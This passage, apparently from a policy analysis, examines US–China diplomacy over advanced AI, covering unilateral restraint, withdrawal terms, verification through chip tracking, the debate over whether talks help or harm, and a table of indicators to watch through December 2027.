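A government could also move first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that several steps taken by the United States alone might reassure a rival even if a single step would not. The nuclear withdrawals of 1991 were similar, but by then the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to be rid of the weapons, whereas neither the United States nor China now wants to give up advanced AI.

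Governments would also want a way to relax or leave an agreement. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends that the limit hold for a fixed period, after which a new body would set the conditions for relaxing it, and that members give four months' notice before withdrawing. No one has yet built a leading data centre in less than four months, so the other members could respond before a country outside the agreement caught up.

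### Where the comparison with older weapons breaks down

Private companies build the most advanced AI. The navies that negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement could order their captains to obey it, but Bessent cannot order a laboratory to report an accident unless American law allows it. Governments can still move companies quickly when they want to. On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control order on two of its models, and the company withdrew one of them from the public. If companies failed to report incidents, that would partly reflect a choice by their governments.

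Inspectors also have no physical measurement that reveals whether a model will behave dangerously. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Chips are easier to track than models because only a few companies can make them, so most verification proposals concentrate on hardware.

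The technology also changes faster than diplomats usually work. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months, while the first START treaty took nine years to negotiate. A limit based on the number of calculations soon goes out of date, because better methods get more from the same amount of computing. A trigger based on an event, such as the theft of model weights, should last longer. Officials could still revise the list of triggers every few months and leave disputes to the yearly review.

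The same officials who discuss AI risk also negotiate trade, and chips are the subject Beijing cares about most. American rules from January 2026 require some chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing. Fudan CGAIG, a research centre in Shanghai, says this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors. These fears are a serious obstacle to checking limits through hardware, because Chinese officials may see a chip that reports its location to American servers as a back door, even if American experts see it as a verification tool.

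### The dispute over whether to talk

Supporters argue that talks require little and deal with dangers neither government can contain alone. Singer notes that someone can misuse a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause harm anywhere. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want technical officials to meet often and exchange methods without either side making concessions. Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology, want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The Incidents at Sea reviews support this view, since officers who met every year could still settle complaints after the invasion of Afghanistan.

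If each side does only what it would have done anyway under the Brookings approach, the talks spread good ideas sooner but cannot solve an assurance problem. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander criticise, wants agreements that place some limits on both countries. Such agreements could change more, but they would need verification that does not yet exist.

The sceptics have good historical evidence too. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but warns that discussion can drift towards enforceable limits that let rivals catch up. Its examples are the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan evaded, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke. Both are good reasons to refuse limits that nobody can check, but weaker reasons to refuse a warning system, because it imposes no limits.

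A second worry is that Beijing will use the talks to buy time. In 2015 Barack Obama shelved sanctions on Chinese hackers in return for a promise, but compliance weakened within a few years. So far the AI talks do not seem to have held back American restrictions in the same way, since Washington tightened its chip rules during the talks.

China might also learn things from the talks that help it compete, as its weapons scientists did from American laboratories. Singer proposes keeping the most sensitive material out and having American developers advise on what to exclude. That would reduce the risk but not remove it, because even knowing how a rival organises its testing is useful.

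The fear that talks will lead to US concessions on chips has the most evidence behind it. Singer writes that the Chinese delegation came to the 2024 Geneva talks hoping to get export controls lifted. Beijing has also sought concessions for joining earlier channels, according to Elmgren and Koh, who think the best protection is for both governments to be about equally afraid of accidents. There are signs of this fear in China, where the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Xi has warned of "technological loss of control". Singer rejects trading chips for safety promises, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Even McGuire, who wants tighter controls, thinks they would not rule out co-operation on safety.

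The cases sceptics cite mostly show what happens when a government makes concessions in return for a promise it cannot check. Washington can avoid that by offering nothing for China's participation. If Beijing then refuses even to name a duty officer, Washington will have learned something without giving up much.

### Signs to watch by December 2027

| Sign | Early December 2026 | Rung it would reach |
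|---|---|---|
| Both governments confirm contacts, a threshold and a deadline | None | 3 |
| Both confirm a drill or a test message | None reported | 3 |
| A government warns of an incident it could have hidden | None reported | 4 or 5 |
| Leading Chinese developers publish safety results with a release | 5 of 10 | 4, if they use tests that officials agreed in the talks |
| A military order in either country applies the Shenzhen understanding | None known | 3, or 4 if forces change a weapon or procedure |
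| The channel answers during a quarrel over Taiwan or chips | Untested | 4 |

A warning that a government could have withheld would be the best evidence, but there may be no such warning even if the channel works. If incidents that meet the threshold happen once a year on average, there is about a 37 per cent chance of none in a given year. Drills do not depend on an accident, so a year without a drill would be stronger evidence that the channel is failing than a year without a warning.

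Other signs would suggest that the talks are failing. Beijing might refuse to name its contacts unless Washington grants a chip licence, or the next session might be postponed again without explanation. The clearest sign would be a leak or company report revealing a serious incident that one government knew about and never mentioned to the other.
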